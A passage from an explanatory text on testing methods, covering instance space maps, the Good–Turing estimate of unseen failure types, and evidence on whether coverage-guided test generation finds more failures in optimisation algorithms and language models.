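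Randomly generated instances often failed to reveal this difference. The algorithms tied on 68 percent of them, but on only 17 percent of instances generated to resemble real timetables, though the researchers had designed these realistic instances partly to make the algorithms perform differently. Smith-Miles and Muñoz observe that random instances typically cluster near the middle of such maps, with average values for every feature. The 21 real timetables, from the University of Udine, lay well away from the random instances.

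Empty areas on the map show where to generate new instances. Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2019), in *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, generated test functions for such areas, to be used with algorithms that look for the lowest value of an unknown function by trying different inputs. They chose target points on the map and started with random formulas. Their program repeatedly changed and recombined the formulas, favouring those whose features placed them closer to a target. The resulting functions reached far beyond the area occupied by a standard benchmark.

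Researchers have made similar maps in other fields. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) found that common benchmarks for automated testing tools occupy only a small part of its map. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) uses sparse areas of its map to suggest new driving scenarios.

A map can show only differences in the features that someone measured, and reducing those features to two dimensions loses more information. In the work on functions, the two coordinates kept 51 percent of the variation in the benchmark's eight features. A small failure region could therefore be hidden among instances that look ordinary on the map. Some empty areas may also not matter in practice, because no user would ever submit an instance that falls there.

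### Failure types not yet seen

All these metrics need a list in advance. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing, instead uses the failures that testers have already found. They sort N failures into types and count the types that occurred exactly once, N₁. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is then about

N₁ / N

Suppose the travel company finds 50 failures in 20,000 randomly chosen emails. Of these, 21 involve midnight, 13 time zones, 7 the change to summer time and 3 leap years. The other six are each of a different type. The estimate is 6/50, so about 12 percent of further failures should be of a type nobody has seen. Dividing by the number of emails instead gives 6/20,000, so about 0.03 percent of emails should trigger such a failure.

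To see why this works, set aside each of the 50 failures in turn and ask whether its type appears among the other 49. It does not for exactly six of them. More formally, if a type makes up a share p of all failures, the chance that it occurs exactly once among N is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by N gives

the sum of p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

which is exactly the chance that a failure is of a new type when testers have already seen N − 1 others.

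With only six types seen once, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. An estimate of zero is no more conclusive than a test with no failures, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

The estimate also assumes that the failures are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and a deliberate search breaks this assumption. If the Go adversary that learned the ring attack beat KataGo a thousand times in the same way, the estimate would be zero, even though KataGo was also vulnerable to the gift attack. Removing duplicates from a list of bugs has the opposite effect, because every type then occurs once and the estimate is 100 percent however thorough the testing was.

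The estimate also depends on how people define the types. It will be higher if rings of different sizes count as different failures than if all rings count as one. It doesn't indicate how harmful an unseen type might be.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and find more failures, so a fair comparison has to keep the number of tests fixed. In the train-control study, four-way tests found more of the planted faults than two-way tests, but covering four-way combinations also takes more tests, which may account for some of the gain.

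Ren and colleagues fixed the number of new texts at 10,000 and counted how many changed a model's answer. They made these texts by altering existing ones, replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. In the guided searches, any altered text that raised coverage became a starting point for further changes.

| Search | Texts that changed the answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
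| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by boundary coverage, upper limit only | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The original neuron coverage metric added only 15 failures, well within what chance could produce. All three metrics together increased the number of failures found by 29 percent. A random search would need about 12,900 texts to find as many, so guidance is worthwhile only if it increases the running time by less than 29 percent. The researchers don't report the random search's running time, so we can't tell whether it does.

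The gain may also come from changing the same text repeatedly. The guided searches did this to some texts, while the random search apparently started from the original texts each time. Repeated changes could alter more answers even if coverage were irrelevant. They could also change a text's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct. A better control would also make repeated changes but choose which texts to change further at random. Counting types of failure would help too, since 2,045 failures of a few types may be less informative than 1,589 of many types.

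For the optimisation functions, the evidence depends on the algorithm. The table shows how often a function was hard for one algorithm in particular. The researchers evolved "copies" to have the same features as existing functions, and aimed "map-filling" functions at points spread across the whole map.

| Functions | BFGS, 2 variables | Nelder–Mead, 2 variables | Nelder–Mead, 10 variables | BIPOP-CMA-ES, 10 variables |
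|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 11% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Copies | 25% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Map-filling | 19% | 8% | 14% | 0% |

Higher coverage exposed more weaknesses in Nelder–Mead, because the map-filling functions were hard for it much more often than the copies were. The copies exposed even more weaknesses in BFGS than the map-filling functions did. Since the copies' features were close to those of the standard functions, the features must miss some of what makes a function hard for BFGS. The map-filling functions revealed no particular weakness in BIPOP-CMA-ES, and 10 percent of those with ten variables were easy only for that algorithm.

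There is less evidence for concept coverage. Bohacek and colleagues suggest writing new questions about underrepresented concepts, but they did not test whether models fail on such questions more often. Testers could check this by writing equal numbers of questions about rare and common concepts, matched for difficulty as judged by people, and comparing the failure rates and the number of different failure types.
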